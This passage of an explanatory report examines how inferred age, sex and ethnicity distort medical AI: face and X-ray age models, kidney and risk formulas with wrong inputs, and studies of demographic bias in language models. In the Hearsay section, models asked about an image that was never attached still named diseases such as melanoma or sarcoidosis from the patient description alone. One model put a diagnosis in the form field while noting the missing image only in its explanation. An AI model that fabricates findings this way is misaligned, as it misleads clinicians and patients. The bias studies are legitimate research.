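A model may also have learned to recognise hospitals instead of patients. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that appeared to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 in chest X-rays but had partly learned where the images came from. The same could happen with race. If a developer combines X-rays from one hospital with mostly Black patients and another with mostly white ones, a model can predict race well by telling the hospitals apart, but that would be useless at a third hospital. Tissue slides carry a similar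 risk. Chen and colleagues cite research in which models identified the hospital that supplied a slide, even after software had evened out differences in staining.

A hospital could check a predictor on its own patients whose age, sex or race is on file, and adjust the cut-off to suit them. This would catch many of these problems, but patients with blank fields may differ from those with complete records. The Stanford collection lists race as unknown for 28% of patients, and Gichoya and colleagues couldn't measure accuracy for people whose race they didn't know. They also left out Native American patients, because there were too few, and Hispanic patients, because the collections recorded them inconsistently. A network trained on the remaining three groups would still label a Native American patient Asian, Black or white.

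## Does illness distort the estimate?

Developers of facial age estimators often leave sick people out of the training data too. The large public collections mostly show actors, politicians and other people who were well enough to appear in public. An estimator trained on these images learns what healthy people look like at each age. If cancer makes a 60-year-old look like a healthy 67-year-old, its estimate will probably be 67.

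The error caused by illness tends to grow as the illness gets worse, so it is largest in the patients who most need a diagnosis. A blurry photograph, by contrast, causes errors for healthy and sick people alike. Developers who test only on healthy volunteers won't find the error caused by illness.

### FaceAge

*FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs* (Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that researchers in Boston and Maastricht built to measure this error and use it. They used photographs of 58,851 people aged 60 or over, nearly all from IMDb-Wiki, a collection of portraits from film and encyclopedia pages. They kept 2,547 photographs from UTKFace for a first check and trained the model on the rest. They assumed that these people were in average health for their age. They left patients out of the training data so that, if that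 assumption held, any years the model added to a patient's real age would reflect the patient's condition and not a fault in the model.

The researchers then ran FaceAge on 6,196 people with cancer, using photographs clinic staff took before radiotherapy. On average, the model estimated them to be 4.79 years older than they were. For presumably healthy people in UTKFace, the average gap was 0.35 years.

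Cancer probably doesn't explain all of that difference. The paper's summary describes the 4.79 years as a difference from patients without cancer, but in the results section it is the gap between the cancer patients' estimates and their own ages. Bontempi and colleagues also tested 535 Boston patients with benign tumours or a precancerous breast condition. These patients had a median gap of 3.41 years, compared with 4.55 for the cancer patients.

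Differences between the photographs may be part of the reason. Clinic staff used ordinary cameras without professional lighting, while many of the training pictures show celebrities, some of them retouched or cosmetically altered. The healthy baseline, UTKFace, is also doubtful because its age labels came from DEX, a program trained on the same IMDb-Wiki portraits as FaceAge.

Cancer patients who looked older tended to die sooner. Among 4,906 Dutch patients, each extra ten years of FaceAge was associated with a 15% higher death rate after adjustment for chronological age, sex and type of cancer. In 573 Boston patients with chest tumours, FaceAge predicted survival after adjustment for cancer stage, smoking and other factors, but chronological age did not. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy* reports a 39% higher death rate per decade of face age in patients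 with early-stage lung cancer.

Bontempi and colleagues also asked five senior doctors, three trainees and two researchers without medical training to predict which of 100 patients with incurable cancer would be alive after six months. From the photograph alone, their average AUROC was 0.61, not far above guessing. The doctors reached 0.74 when they also had the patients' charts and 0.80 when they had a risk model that included FaceAge. The risk model alone scored 0.81.

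That result doesn't isolate the effect of FaceAge, because the risk model also used ten facts from the chart, such as recent hospital admissions and where the cancer had spread. Doctors may have improved because a formula weighs those facts more consistently than a person does. A comparison with the same formula minus FaceAge would show what the face contributed.

In a larger study, *FaceAge as a biomarker for prognosis and treatment stratification* (Lee, Haugg and colleagues, 2025), the same group ran the model on 24,556 cancer patients aged 60 or over. It overestimated the age of 65% of them. Gaps of ten years or more were more likely in patients with deadlier cancers and in those whose treatment aimed only to relieve symptoms. They were also more likely in women and in the younger patients. Patients with such a gap had a 26% higher death rate after adjustment for other factors.

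### FAHR-FaceAge and FAHR-FaceSurvival

The group trained its newer models on far more photographs. Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, hid three-quarters of each of 40.6 million unlabelled face images and trained a network to fill in the missing parts. They then adapted the network into two models. FAHR-FaceAge estimates age and was trained on 749,935 public photographs with age labels. FAHR-FaceSurvival gives a risk score without estimating age, and its training data were the photographs and survival times of 34,389 Boston cancer patients. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final study in October 2026.

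In the 2025 preprint, FAHR-FaceAge had an average error of 5.1 years on public photographs of presumably healthy people. That is much larger than the errors of the best algorithms in NIST's test, though the photographs differ too much for a fair comparison. On 4,892 Dutch cancer patients, the average error rose to 6.99 years, and the estimates were 4.70 years too high on average. The model overestimated the age of nearly half of these patients by five years or more.

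| Model | People | Age gap (years) |
|---|---|---|
| FaceAge | Presumably healthy people in UTKFace | 0.35 (mean) |
| FaceAge | Boston patients without cancer | 3.41 (median) |
| FaceAge | US and Dutch cancer patients | 4.79 (mean), 4.55 (median) |
| FAHR-FaceAge | US radiotherapy patients | 1.1 (median) |
| FAHR-FaceAge | Dutch radiotherapy patients | 4.70 (mean), 4.4 (median) |

The last two rows make it hard to read the gap as a measure of illness. The median gap was only 1.1 years among the 38,211 US patients, although they seem to have been sicker than the Dutch patients. More than a quarter of the US test set had cancer that had spread. None of the Dutch patients in the FaceAge study did, and they came from the same clinic as the Dutch patients in these rows and are probably mostly the same people. Something other than cancer must therefore affect the gap, such as the camera, the lighting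 or smoking habits. In the FaceAge study, current smokers looked almost three years older than other patients.

Within each hospital, the gap still helped predict death. Of the US patients who looked more than 20 years older than they were, 21.4% died within 90 days, compared with fewer than 5% of those who looked at least ten years younger. But few patients are at these extremes. Haugg and colleagues also report that the age gap alone had a C-index of 0.57, meaning it correctly ranked which of two patients would die first about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

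FAHR-FaceSurvival did better, with a C-index of 0.72, although this ranged from 0.53 to 0.88 across subgroups. More than half of the patients in its highest-risk band died within 90 days, compared with 2% in the lowest. Its scores correlated only weakly with the age gap (0.21), so a model meant to predict death from a face does not need to estimate age first.

Rice (2026), in *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death*, reported warnings from outside experts that the technology isn't ready for clinical use. The health-journalism critic Gary Schwitzer agreed, calling it an interesting concept but "not yet ready for prime time" in the subtitle of *Predicting cancer survival from a single selfie?* (Schwitzer, 2026). The limitations listed by the developers support that view. They studied only cancer patients, mainly at Western hospitals, and haven't yet tested in a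 trial whether patients benefit when doctors use the scores.

### X-ray age

Illness also changes the chest, and researchers have included sick people in the training data for chest X-rays. Ieki, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis*, trained a network on about 102,000 US X-rays, many of which showed disease. Its average error was 3.67 years on images held back from the same collection and 4.95 years on a Japanese collection.

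They then tried it on 1,562 people admitted to a Tokyo hospital with acute heart failure. The estimates still rose with age, with a correlation of 0.77. But a stricter measure, the intraclass correlation, also penalises estimates that are consistently too high or too low, and it fell from 0.957 on the US test images to 0.257. The network could still roughly sort these patients from younger to older, but its answers were poor as ages in years. (The figure doesn't show in which direction they were wrong.)

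Some diseases raised the estimated age. Scarred lungs added 1.4 years on average, and fluid around the lungs added 0.8. Among the heart failure patients, those with atrial fibrillation had estimates 1.2 years higher than others of the same age. For each extra year of X-ray age, the rate of death or readmission for heart failure was 1.9% higher, after adjustment for real age and standard measures of heart and kidney function. For ten extra years of X-ray age, that compounds to about 21%.

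Including sick patients in the training data helps a little but doesn't remove the problem. When Ieki and colleagues trained the network only on X-rays without abnormal findings, it did slightly worse on the test images. But training on the more varied X-rays didn't prevent the breakdown in heart failure. A radiologist might not notice a bad estimate either. When seven doctors guessed ages from the Japanese X-rays, even their averaged guesses were off by ten years.

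Factors other than illness can also affect X-ray age. Stambollxhiu, Kumpf and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-derived biological age from preoperative chest radiographs predicts mortality*, applied another model, CXR-Age, to 1,269 people before heart procedures in Munich. The model had first been trained to predict age and then adjusted to predict death. Patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter were 80 on average and had a serious heart condition, yet the model estimated their average age at 74. It overestimated the age of the other patients, who were 65 on average, by two years. It seems unlikely that the older group had unusually youthful chests. The estimates cover a narrower range than the real ages, so they are too low for old people and too high for younger ones, much as uneven training data can shift face estimates towards the middle of the age range.

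For individual patients, CXR-Age was usually between 17.5 years below and 15.2 years above their actual age, which is too imprecise to replace a recorded date of birth. CXR-Age predicted death within 30 days better than EuroSCORE II, a standard surgical risk score, in both groups. It also predicted death better than chronological age did, but that difference could have been due to chance because only 19 patients died.

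### Photographs from an emergency department

Cancer and heart failure change a body over months or years, but a person can also come to look ill within hours. In a study published in *Nature Communications* in November 2026, a Danish team tested whether a model can detect this. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026), staff at the emergency department of Herlev Hospital near Copenhagen sometimes photograph patients to prevent mix-ups. University of Copenhagen researchers used nearly 28,000 of these pictures to train a model that predicts death within a day, a week or a month.

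Morten Scheibye-Knudsen, the senior researcher, said the model was 34% better at predicting early death than the early warning score, which staff calculate from breathing, pulse, oxygen level, blood pressure and alertness. Among patients staff had judged low-risk, the model identified a subgroup whose risk of death was more than 13 times higher. The absolute risk could still be small. If one in 2,000 low-risk patients normally died, a 13-fold increase would mean about one in 150.

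The early warning score, as described there, doesn't include age. Old people are more likely to die, and a face shows roughly how old someone is, so a model could outperform the score partly by estimating age from the photograph. The hospital already knows most patients' ages, and adding them to the score would make the comparison fairer.

Timing could also distort the comparison. A patient's condition can change within an hour, so a photograph taken after the vital signs were measured would contain more recent information than the score. If staff had already started treatment, the photograph might show an oxygen tube, and the model could then predict death from the staff's decision to give oxygen. A fair test would need a photograph and a score from the same moment, before treatment. The researchers say that the model needs more testing in clinical settings and that they do not yet know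 which bodily changes it responds to.

The study suggests that photographs taken in an emergency department show signs of acute illness around the eyes, nose and mouth and in the colour of the skin. Its model doesn't estimate age, but a program that does would process images with the same signs in that department, where staff are most likely to meet patients of unknown age.

### Ethnicity, cosmetic treatment and lighting

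A gap between a patient's estimated and actual age looks the same whether it comes from illness, ethnicity or lighting. The evidence on ethnicity is limited. Bontempi and colleagues found that ethnicity affected FaceAge's estimates "although not substantially", but they measured this mostly on UTKFace, a public dataset of face photos. Their Boston patient groups were about 85% white, and the Dutch clinic doesn't record ethnicity.

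Haugg and colleagues report that FAHR-FaceAge's estimates correlated with real age at 0.81 for Black people and between 0.86 and 0.91 for the other groups. A consistent error, such as adding ten years to every Black patient's age, would not lower the correlation. The gap between estimated and real age was also less strongly linked to survival in Black and Hispanic patients than in white and Asian ones, so doctors would learn less from the gap about Black and Hispanic patients.

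The preprint also reports that FAHR-FaceSurvival gave women higher risk scores than men (0.357 against 0.214), although the men in the test group died at a higher rate. Either the two figures are swapped or the model overestimates women's risk.

The researchers compared pairs of photographs of the same people to test the effects of cosmetic changes and photo conditions. Nose surgery raised the estimated age by 1.1 years on average. Facelifts, eyelid surgery, makeup, lighting, expression and camera angle made no statistically significant difference. Raymond Mak, one of the developers, called this consistency surprising in Mass General Brigham's *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026). The surgery tests didn't cover injections such as Botox, which are much more common than facelifts. Individual estimates can also change considerably even when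 the average change is near zero, and the researchers warn in the preprint that lighting, expression and image quality can affect accuracy.

These pairs came from public collections, not hospitals. None of these studies compared photographs of the same patients under ward lighting and in daylight, which would show how much of a patient's age gap is due to the lighting.

### A sign of illness or a wrong age

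The gap between a patient's estimated and actual age is useful for prognosis, but it is an error when the estimate is meant to replace a missing date of birth. An ideal model for replacing birth dates would return 60 for every 60-year-old, however ill, so its age gap would always be zero and couldn't help predict survival. Improving a model for one purpose can therefore make it worse for the other. Average error on healthy people doesn't show which purpose a model suits.

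Calculating the gap also requires the patient's real age. If the model estimates 70 and the birth date shows that the patient is 60, the doctor can see that the patient looks ten years too old. Without the birth date, an estimate of 70 fits a healthy 70-year-old and a sick 60-year-old equally well. So the studies of FaceAge and X-ray age don't support using these models when the patient's age is unknown, because their main finding depends on knowing it.

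The best argument for using the estimate anyway is an experiment by Bontempi and colleagues. They replaced chronological age with FaceAge in TEACHH, a risk score for people receiving palliative radiotherapy. The score then separated patients slightly better. Median survival in the highest-risk group was 0.21 years instead of 0.24, and in the lowest-risk group 2.2 years instead of 1.9. An estimate that rises with illness may be better than chronological age for a score that predicts death and uses age as a rough stand-in for frailty, but it would not be better for following a drug label that specifies a dose by years since birth.

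Disease can also change a patient's estimated age over time. Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) describes a study of 2,276 cancer patients with photographs from at least two courses of radiotherapy. Those whose faces aged faster between the photographs had worse survival. The rate of change may be useful to an oncologist, but software that estimated age at each visit could record a different birth year each time.

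Subtracting a standard correction wouldn't solve this. With the same model, the typical gap was 1.1 years in Boston and 4.4 years in Maastricht, and the gap depends on how ill the patient is. Choosing the right correction would therefore require the diagnosis that the system was supposed to help make.

### Counting the illness twice

The error does particular harm when a diagnostic model receives the estimated age and also examines the face that produced it. Many diagnostic methods work, in effect, like this:

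odds of disease = odds at the patient's age × weight of the signs

Suppose a disease affects 2% of 60-year-olds and 4% of 70-year-olds, and a gaunt, pale face is five times as common in people who have it as in people who don't. Multiplying the odds of 2 to 98 by five gives a gaunt 60-year-old a probability of about 9%. If the record lacks an age and the gauntness makes the estimator output 70, the diagnostic model starts from 4% instead, multiplies the odds by five, and gets 17%. The gaunt face has raised the result twice, once through the age estimate and once as a sign of disease, so the patient's estimated risk is nearly double the correct figure.

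The mistake can also make the estimated probability of disease too low, because some models judge a sign by what is normal for the patient's age. If gaunt faces are more common among healthy 70-year-olds, a gaunt face might be only twice as common in people of that age with the disease as in those without it. The calculation then gives about 8%, which is slightly too low. With a weaker sign or a larger age gap, the model could largely miss the illness because it would treat its effects as ordinary ageing. The same could happen with a brain scan if an estimator attributes shrinkage to age and the diagnostic model then treats it as normal for someone that old.

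A developer could avoid both mistakes by training the diagnostic model on ages from the same estimator, so that it learns how much weight to give an estimated age alongside the image of the face. But that model would give the wrong weight to a patient's real age when it is on file, unless the developer also gave the model a way to distinguish real ages from estimated ones.

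## What happens to a diagnosis when the value is wrong?

The harm from a wrong age, sex or ethnicity depends on how the next component uses it. If that component is a published formula, anyone can calculate the effect by entering the right and wrong values and comparing the results. Language models have no such formula, so researchers change the description of a patient and see whether the answer changes.

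### A wrong sex in a kidney test

Muscles produce a waste substance called creatinine, which healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. Laboratories use its level, together with age and sex, to estimate how fast the kidneys are filtering. The National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* sets out the formula that the foundation recommends for adults. For creatinine levels of 0.9 milligrams per decilitre or more, it simplifies to:

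men: 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

women: 143.7 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

Women have less muscle on average, so the same creatinine level suggests weaker kidneys in a woman than in a man. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if the result stays below 60 for at least three months. For a creatinine level of 1.2, the formula gives these results:

| Sex entered | Age 54 | Age 60 | Age 66 |
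|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 72 | 69 | 67 |
| Female | 54 | 52 | 50 |

Entering the wrong sex puts the result on the wrong side of the cutoff of 60 at all three ages. An age error of six years, about the average for GigaPevt's estimator, changes the result by less than 4%. The age would have to be wrong by 47 years to change the result as much as the wrong sex does.

If an estimator labels a healthy 60-year-old man as female, he may have repeat tests and lower drug doses for kidney disease he doesn't have. If it labels a woman with early kidney disease as male, her doctor may miss the disease. Mislabelling a man as female would push any true kidney function result between 60 and 80 below the threshold of 60. Overestimating a man's age by six years would do so only if his true result was between 60 and about 62.

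At a creatinine level of 0.6, the full formula gives about 111 for a 60-year-old man and 103 for a woman of the same age. Both results are in the healthy range, so entering the wrong sex would do no harm in this case.

Current equations for estimating kidney function (eGFR) use sex assigned at birth, according to *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a page from NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute. If an image-based estimator labels a bearded transgender man male, it selects the version for people assigned male at birth. The female version might not suit him either, because testosterone builds muscle, which tends to raise creatinine.

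Age matters much more when it determines which equation to use. Tufts Medicine's *Implementation of 2021 CKD EPI Equations* (2023) recommends the adult equation from age 18 and the bedside Schwartz equation for younger patients. The Schwartz equation multiplies height in centimetres by 0.413 and divides the result by creatinine. For a 17-year-old boy 175 centimetres tall with a creatinine of 1.0, it gives 72. If an estimator estimated his age as 19, the adult equation would give 111.

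Doctors also often use an older formula, Cockcroft-Gault, to set drug doses, although Tufts Medicine's *estimating equations* no longer recommends it:

(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), × 0.85 for women

Here, a six-year error changes the result by 7.5% at age 60 and 10% at age 80. A 76-year-old man who weighs 70 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 1.2 gets a result of 52. If the software estimates his age as 82, the result is 47. The US label for the blood thinner rivaroxaban lowers the dose for atrial fibrillation when the result is 50 or below, so he would get too little of the drug.

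### A wrong age near a cut-off

Many clinical rules treat patients differently once they turn 65. CHA2DS2-VASc, the stroke-risk score, adds its first point for age at 65. CRB-65, a pneumonia score, gives one point each for confusion, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or over. The Canadian CT Head Rule recommends a CT scan for everyone aged 65 or over with certain minor head injuries.

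GigaPevt's average age error is 5.74 years. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 7.2 years, and the program would place about 24% of 60-year-olds at or above the cut-off of 65. The share would be 8% at age 55 and 44% at age 64. A program with an average error of 3.2 years, like the best ones in NIST's test for people over 50, would still place about 11% of 60-year-olds at 65 or over.

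If a 60-year-old with pneumonia and no other CRB-65 points were mistaken for 65, their score would rise from 0 to 1. British guidance classes that as intermediate instead of low risk, so the patient might go to hospital unnecessarily. The same error would raise the stroke score of a 60-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure from 1 to 2. European guidelines would then recommend a blood thinner instead of advising his doctor to consider one.

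Underestimating age can be more dangerous. The same estimator would put about a third of 68-year-olds below 65, so a doctor who relied on it might not scan a 68-year-old with a head injury. Some of these patients may be unable to give their age, because the CT rule covers people who were disoriented, lost their memory or passed out.

If illness made a group of 60-year-olds look five years older on average, the estimator would put half of them at 65 or over.

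### A wrong ethnicity in a risk score

GigaPevt's accuracy for ethnicity is 87.6%. Suppose the program correctly identifies 87.6% of a group's members and correctly excludes 87.6% of everyone else. If the group makes up 50 of 1,000 patients, the program will assign about 44 members and 118 non-members to it, so only 27% of the people assigned to the group will belong to it.

Those mistakes could affect QRISK3, the calculator that British guidance recommends for estimating the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. It has nine ethnic categories and gives a Pakistani man about 1.6 times the risk of an otherwise identical white man. If the white man's risk is 8%, the Pakistani man's is between 12% and 13%. British guidance recommends offering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when the risk is 10% or more, so only the Pakistani man would qualify.

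QRISK3 treats a patient with no recorded ethnicity as white. If the 50 patients in the example were Pakistani and nobody had recorded their ethnicity, the calculator would underestimate the risk for all of them. The estimator would correct this for 44 of them, but the calculator would then usually overestimate the risk for the 118 patients wrongly labelled Pakistani. Using the estimator could still be worthwhile, because offering a statin needlessly may do less harm than failing to offer one that is needed.

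A typical face classifier couldn't make this correction. QRISK3 has separate categories for Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi patients and assigns them different risks. FairFace has only one corresponding group, "Indian", so a classifier trained on its labels can't distinguish between the three.

Other calculations have dropped race, so a wrong guess about it no longer affects them. The 2021 kidney equation, for example, no longer multiplies a Black patient's result by 1.159. NIDDK explains that race doesn't reliably account for genetic diversity. Removing it introduced a small bias, which the institute considers acceptable for routine decisions. Doctors can reduce that bias by also measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood. PREVENT, the American Heart Association's 2023 heart-risk calculator, and the revised US calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean also leave out race.

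### What makes an error matter

The three examples follow the same pattern:

chance of a wrong decision = chance of a wrong value × chance that the error changes the decision × chance that nobody catches it

GigaPevt gets sex wrong for about 6% of people. If that mistake changed the kidney diagnosis for one in five of those people, and staff caught half of the mistakes, about 62 patients in 10,000 would get the wrong diagnosis. GigaPevt gets ethnicity wrong twice as often, but the 2021 kidney equation doesn't use ethnicity, so these mistakes wouldn't change its result. Age estimates are nearly always at least slightly wrong. This matters little in that equation but a great deal when a patient is close to a cut-off.

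The chance that someone notices a wrong value also varies by trait. A nurse who sees "male" in a woman's record will probably correct it, but the error can go unnoticed if the laboratory's software has already used the entry and reported only the result. An age of 66 for a 60-year-old is much harder to spot. If the patient looks 66, the nurse is likely to make the same mistake as the estimator. In a telehealth conversation with no clinician, only the patient could catch the error, and only if the assistant mentions the value it used.

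### Diagnoses from a description alone

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested what language models do when a demographic description is all the information they have about a patient. Vohra told the models that one image was attached, but attached none, and asked them for a description and final diagnosis of a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a "skin mole". Twelve versions of the prompt began with a line such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", covering two ages, two sexes and the words "white", "Black" and "brown". A thirteenth had no demographic description.

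Vohra sent each prompt 100 times to each of three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a total of 11,700 requests. The models had to fill in a form and could leave the diagnosis blank, which was the right response. The table shows the most common diagnosis for some of the descriptions, with its share of the 100 answers.

| Patient described | Claude, skin | Claude, chest | GPT-5.4, skin | GPT-5.4, chest |
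|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | none | none | harmless mole 16% | pneumonia 7% |
| White man, 65 | melanoma 94% | none | melanoma 40% | chronic lung disease 41% |
| White woman, 65 | melanoma 5% | none | melanoma 30% | hiatal hernia 43% |
| Black man, 65 | none | none | harmless growth 58% | sarcoidosis 34% |
| White man, 32 | harmless mole 3% | none | harmless mole 47% | collapsed lung 54% |
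| White woman, 32 | none | none | harmless mole 42% | sarcoidosis 53% |
| Black man, 32 | none | sarcoidosis 43% | harmless mole 43% | sarcoidosis 77% |
| Black woman, 32 | none | sarcoidosis 13% | harmless mole 50% | sarcoidosis 77% |

Gemini nearly always left the diagnosis blank. Claude usually did too, but changing "woman" to "man" for a 65-year-old white patient raised how often it diagnosed melanoma from 5% to 94%. In one answer about a chest X-ray, Claude gave the diagnosis as "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)". Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

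An image can be missing in a clinic, for example if software retrieves a patient's record but not the scan. If a face estimator had supplied the patient's sex, an error in that value could determine whether the form showed a suspected cancer.

Staff might not notice the missing image either. In 62 of its 94 fabricated diagnoses for the older white man, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that there was no image but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A program that reads only that field would receive the diagnosis without the warning.

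Vohra also checked whether rewording the prompts had a similar effect, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution to 1 when they don't overlap. For the skin prompt, the divergence between the answers about the older white man and those with no description was 0.83. Rewording the same request produced a divergence of at most 0.08 in Claude's answers.

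When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion" in the prompt, Claude left the diagnosis blank all 100 times for the same man. The 94% rate is therefore specific to one prompt and may not hold in a clinic. GPT-5.4's main answer barely changed in a similar test on a 65-year-old "brown" woman.

Vohra notes that melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the experiment can't separate prejudice from knowledge of disease rates. But sarcoidosis affects well under 1% of Black Americans. Someone who knew only that a chest X-ray came from a 32-year-old Black patient would do better to guess that it was normal, so disease rates are a poor explanation for GPT-5.4's 77%.

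### Changing the patient inside the model

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct evidence of exaggeration in an older model. OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote descriptions of imaginary patients with sarcoidosis and made 98% of them women and 69% of them Black. Among US patients with the disease, about 64% are women and 38% are Black.

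Ahsan and colleagues then changed a patient's sex or race inside the model without stating the new value in the prompt. A language model converts each word into numbers and processes them through a series of layers. The researchers recorded the numbers that one layer produced for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male". They doubled these numbers and inserted them at the same layer while the model was processing a different patient's case. They did the same for "Female", "White" and "Black".

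For the main test, the researchers used 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety. To compare the sexes, they replaced words such as "she" and "female" with "patient". They then asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the female numbers than with the male ones, and 8.25 points more often with the Black numbers than with the white ones. The difference by race varied widely across four versions of the question. When the researchers stated the patient's sex or race in the prompt instead, the differences were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race.

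Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the difference by sex isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers also tested the model on cases with one correct diagnosis. In one, a 63-year-old had a worsening cough and traces of blood, and the model ranked the possible causes 500 times. The average position of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between the male and female versions. In another case, it differed by 0.08 places between the Black and white versions. Both differences are small, and each comes from a single case.

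The experiment shows that a demographic value can change the model's answer even when the prompt doesn't mention the value. A reviewer who read only the prompt could not tell which value the model had used.

### Larger studies of language models

Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the patient's gender and ethnicity in difficult published cases with known answers. GPT-4o was right 1.9 percentage points more often when the patient was described as white, and 2.3 points less often when the patient was described as Black, than when the case gave no ethnicity. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, and later studies have used far more cases or responses.

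*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), one of the largest studies, audits five models on emergency triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. It reports 374,275 assessments. Young and Matthews added invented first names to records from a Boston emergency department. They then made a second version of 9,346 cases with the opposite gender and a new name, leaving the symptoms, vital signs and medicines unchanged. The models rated each version on the five-level scale that most US emergency departments use.

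| Model | Level changed after gender and name swap | Level changed with name, age and gender removed | Swaps that made the woman less urgent, for each that made the man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

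Young and Matthews present removing personal details as a possible remedy for bias, but it also measures random variation. Without the name, age and gender, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any difference between their ratings is noise. For Mistral and Nemotron, swapping the details changed the rating no more often than noise did. Gemini rated identical text very consistently, so nearly all of its changes came from the swap.

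DeepSeek's ratings also changed no more often than noise would explain, but the changes disadvantaged women more often than men. It rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%, whereas random changes should affect both equally. In the chest pain pairs, it rated the woman as less urgent 91 times and the man 10 times. A man with a possible heart attack could therefore get lower priority if he were wrongly labelled as a woman.

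Some of Gemini's sensitivity may have little to do with gender. In a separate test, 18.5% of ratings changed when the researchers replaced only the first name with another typical of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" instead of "Aaliyah". They ran this test through a different provider, which may account for some of the changes.

In a later study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, the same researchers (Young and Matthews, 2026) found almost no demographic effect. They collected 58,080 responses from 17 models. The prompts either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name, covering four racial groups and both sexes. None of 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a ten-point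 scale. The few differences that held up within a single model favoured Black patients.

The study's opioid results were less precise. The part with only six cases couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended a strong opioid. Every model also had to give a short answer in a fixed format, and longer conversations might produce different results.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they tested different tasks and largely different models. The pain study shows how easily an audit can produce a false alarm. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than a white man's. Young and Matthews traced this mostly to one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker. If they had used only that name for white men, they might have reported a racial difference.

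In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to explicit inference, in which the model receives an image and a separate demographic label. They sent 705 dental X-rays to three models with ten combinations of race and sex and two controls, keeping all other patient details the same. Compared with a control that listed race and sex as "Not stated", the labels changed the main diagnosis in 3.2% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.4% for GPT-5.4 and 14.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

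Some of these changes may be noise, as in the triage study, and most of them cancelled out across patients. On the scales for urgency, treatment and outlook, no group's average shifted by as much as 6% of one step. The choice of model made far more difference. Gemini diagnosed impacted teeth in 85.1% of the "Not stated" cases, and Claude did in 2.6%. The researchers didn't check which diagnoses were right, so we can't tell from the study whether the labels made the answers better or worse.

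Even with no values given, GPT-5.4 reported a different level of confidence for 369 of the 705 images when the fields were marked "Not stated" than when the prompt omitted them. A developer who stops sending inferred values would therefore still need to test how the model handles missing ones.

### Effects on patients

No published study appears to have measured what happens to patients when a system uses an age, sex or ethnicity inferred from an image. The kidney, stroke and heart-risk examples are calculations, and the language-model studies used typed descriptions of past or invented cases.

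The triage study comes closest, because Young and Matthews also checked whether the hospital had admitted the patients. Among patients whom a model rated equally urgent, admission rates for women and men differed by at most 2.6 percentage points, and by 1.3 points for DeepSeek. Its ratings predicted admission about equally well for both sexes, even though swapping a patient's gender more often disadvantaged the woman. But hospital staff had made the real decisions years earlier without the models, so the admission records can't show whether following a model's rating would have harmed anyone.

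## Do diagnostic models infer demographics unasked, and does it make them unfair?

A diagnostic model may infer a patient's age, sex and ethnicity from an image even if the hospital leaves them out of the data it sends. Developers have to test for this implicit inference because the inferred values don't appear in any data field or estimator's output.

To test whether a diagnostic model infers demographics unasked, researchers usually take a network trained only to recognise disease, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer to predict a trait such as sex. If the new layer succeeds, the network's intermediate calculations contain information about sex, and researchers say the network encodes it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, ran this test on networks for chest X-rays, eye photographs and skin images.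 All three kinds encoded age and sex, and the chest X-ray networks also encoded race.

A network can encode a trait without using it to make a diagnosis. A network that detects enlarged hearts has to compare the heart with the chest, and chests differ between men and women, so one could infer something about a patient's sex from the network's internal values even if sex never affected the diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it was unclear how to establish whether a network uses such information.

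### How a shortcut works

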